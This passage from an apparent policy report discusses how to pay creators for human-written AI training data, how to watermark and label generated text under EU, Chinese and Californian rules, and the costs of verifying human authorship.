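This is a lemons process, but according to the paper, original creators would not have to leave if the company could pay them separately. The process also depends on the company considering only its current profit, whereas Cai found that a monopolist that plans ahead protects the data it needs. Competition would also help, since a writer can sell the same article to several AI companies.

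The paper proposes an intermediary that bargains for all creators together, much as music societies collect royalties for songwriters. It pays each creator a price per unit of effort plus or minus a fixed sum, and charges the AI company in the same way. The price per unit leads creators to choose the best level of effort, and the fixed sums divide the gain. The results below assume the fully original creator described above, an intermediary with no costs, and an equal split of the gain.

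| Arrangement | Effort | Creator's pay | Creator's profit | AI company's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Free use | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| AI company sets the price | 5 | 2.50 | 1.25 | 2.50 |
| Price of 1 per unit | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0 |
| Intermediary, with a fixed sum | 10 | 7.50 | 2.50 | 2.50 |

At a price of 1 per unit with no fixed sum, the AI company makes no profit and would not take part if the intermediary had any costs. With the fixed sum, the creator's profit is twice what it would be if the company set the price, and the company's profit is no lower.

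The proposal requires the intermediary to know how original everyone is and how hard they work, but original creators left because that quality was hidden. It therefore corrects market power, not the lemons problem. The paper presents it as a benchmark and notes that collective bargaining would probably require an exemption from American competition law. Yahoo's collective licence is similar in form but pays for use rather than originality.

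### Laws that require marks

A government can require marks on generated text instead of paying for proof that text is human. The European Union's AI Act does this in Article 50, which the Digital Omnibus amended in July 2026. Article 50(2) requires companies that provide AI systems to mark their output, including text, in a machine-readable form. According to the law firm Lewis Silkin (2026), this duty has applied since August 2, 2026, to systems launched on or after that date, and since December 2 to older ones.

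A voluntary code sets out how to comply. Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026) explains that the code normally requires at least two kinds of mark, but only one for free-form text, because such text can't carry metadata. Providers must watermark passages longer than 200 tokens. The European Commission had counted 266 signatories by November 18, and Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the section for providers.

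To read these marks, a crawler needs each provider's detection tool, though the code requires providers to make their tools work together by February 2, 2027. The tools must in principle be free, but the law firm PLMJ notes that the code restricts watermark checks on free-form text to specialists because those checks are less reliable. Freshfields lists independent researchers among those guaranteed free access at any volume. A university curator might therefore qualify, but it is less clear whether a commercial developer would. The arrangement seems designed for people checking individual texts rather than crawlers checking a billion pages.

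Publishers have a separate duty under Article 50(4) to label generated text that informs the public on matters of public interest. Garina (2026) points out in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained* that the duty doesn't apply if a person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Much filler also needs no label, because text such as tips for new boat owners is hardly a matter of public interest.

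China's labelling rules, in force since September 1, 2025, also cover text. Providers must add a visible notice and put a hidden mark in the file's metadata. A crawler could read the notice if the publisher left it on the page, but pasting text into a web page normally removes the metadata. Users can ask for a version without the notice if they accept responsibility for labelling it. California's AI Transparency Act requires hidden marks in generated images, video and audio but does not cover text.

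| Rule | Covers text | Could a crawler read the mark? | Start date |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, Article 50(2) | Yes | Only with the provider's detection tool | August 2, 2026, or December 2 for older systems |
| EU, Article 50(4) | Text on matters of public interest, unless a person has reviewed it | Probably, if the publisher adds a label in words | August 2, 2026 |
| China | Yes | Yes, if the publisher keeps the visible notice | September 1, 2025 |
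| California | No | There is no mark on text | August 2, 2026, under a 2025 amendment |

### A common store of human text

Burden and colleagues would instead give newcomers access to text known to be human-written. They propose that holders of large collections from before 2022 share them with anyone who shows a need, for compensation based on reasonable costs. A trustee, perhaps an international organization, would store the old text and keep adding new text verified as human-written. They think text from 2024 may still be clean enough to collect.

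Developers would pay a royalty into a global fund each time they trained on the store. Non-commercial researchers might pay nothing, and some of the money could go to the main contributors. For sensitive material, a developer could use federated learning, in which the model is sent to be trained where the data are held and the developer never receives a copy.

Existing law does little to help newcomers get access to data. Under European competition law, a newcomer must show that the holder of the data dominates its market and has abused its position by refusing access without justification. Such cases take years, and a young AI company can rarely afford one. Germany introduced a more specific rule on access to data in 2021, but Burden and colleagues say it has not yet proved effective.

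The best detectors now catch nearly all unedited generated text in English. This weakens Burden and colleagues' case in one respect, because they write that detection methods are not very effective. Since old web crawls are already public, a trustee would add most by opening up private collections such as emails, where the privacy risk is also greatest. Burden and colleagues warn that someone could hack a central store, leak it or deliberately contaminate it, and that the trustee would have to stay trustworthy for decades.

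### Costs, borders and false claims

A price can be both too low for authors and too high for small developers. TMTPost quotes an executive at the publisher Packt who says AI companies offer about 10 dollars for a permanent licence to train on a book, which he considers economically unattractive. If a book has 100,000 tokens, that is 100 dollars per million tokens, compared with about 6 cents for the rewritten text that Niklaus and colleagues generated. A corpus of 5.9 trillion tokens, the size of Olmo 3's training mix, would cost 590 million dollars at that rate. A few large companies could pay this, but a university or an open project could not. Exclusive licences would widen this gap, and Burden and colleagues note that such licences may break competition law.

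National borders limit both payment and labeling rules. American judges have not agreed on how far fair use extends, and a developer in a country that permits copying without payment would have an advantage over one that has to pay. The EU's marking rules apply to foreign providers if people use their output in the EU, with fines of up to 15 million euros or 3% of worldwide turnover. But Garina notes that the draft guidelines generally exempt platforms that only host what others have generated. A foreign publisher of filler text can run a downloaded model with the watermark switched off, and regulators would struggle even to identify it.

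Once human text sells for more than generated text, sellers have a reason to pass generated text off as human. Suppose a buyer pays 9.50 for each page that passes as human and has a detector that catches 97% of generated pages. A seller then receives an average of about 0.29 per generated page, and loses money if each page costs 1 to produce. If each page costs 0.01, the seller makes a large profit even though only 3% get through. The buyer could ban anyone caught cheating, but this works only if sellers can't return under another name.

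Buyers would therefore have to verify who their sellers are, which again costs the most per page for small sites. They would also have to decide whether an article corrected by a chatbot still counts as human. A detector's false alarm would do more harm than in a free crawl, because an honest writer could lose the contract as well as a place in the corpus.
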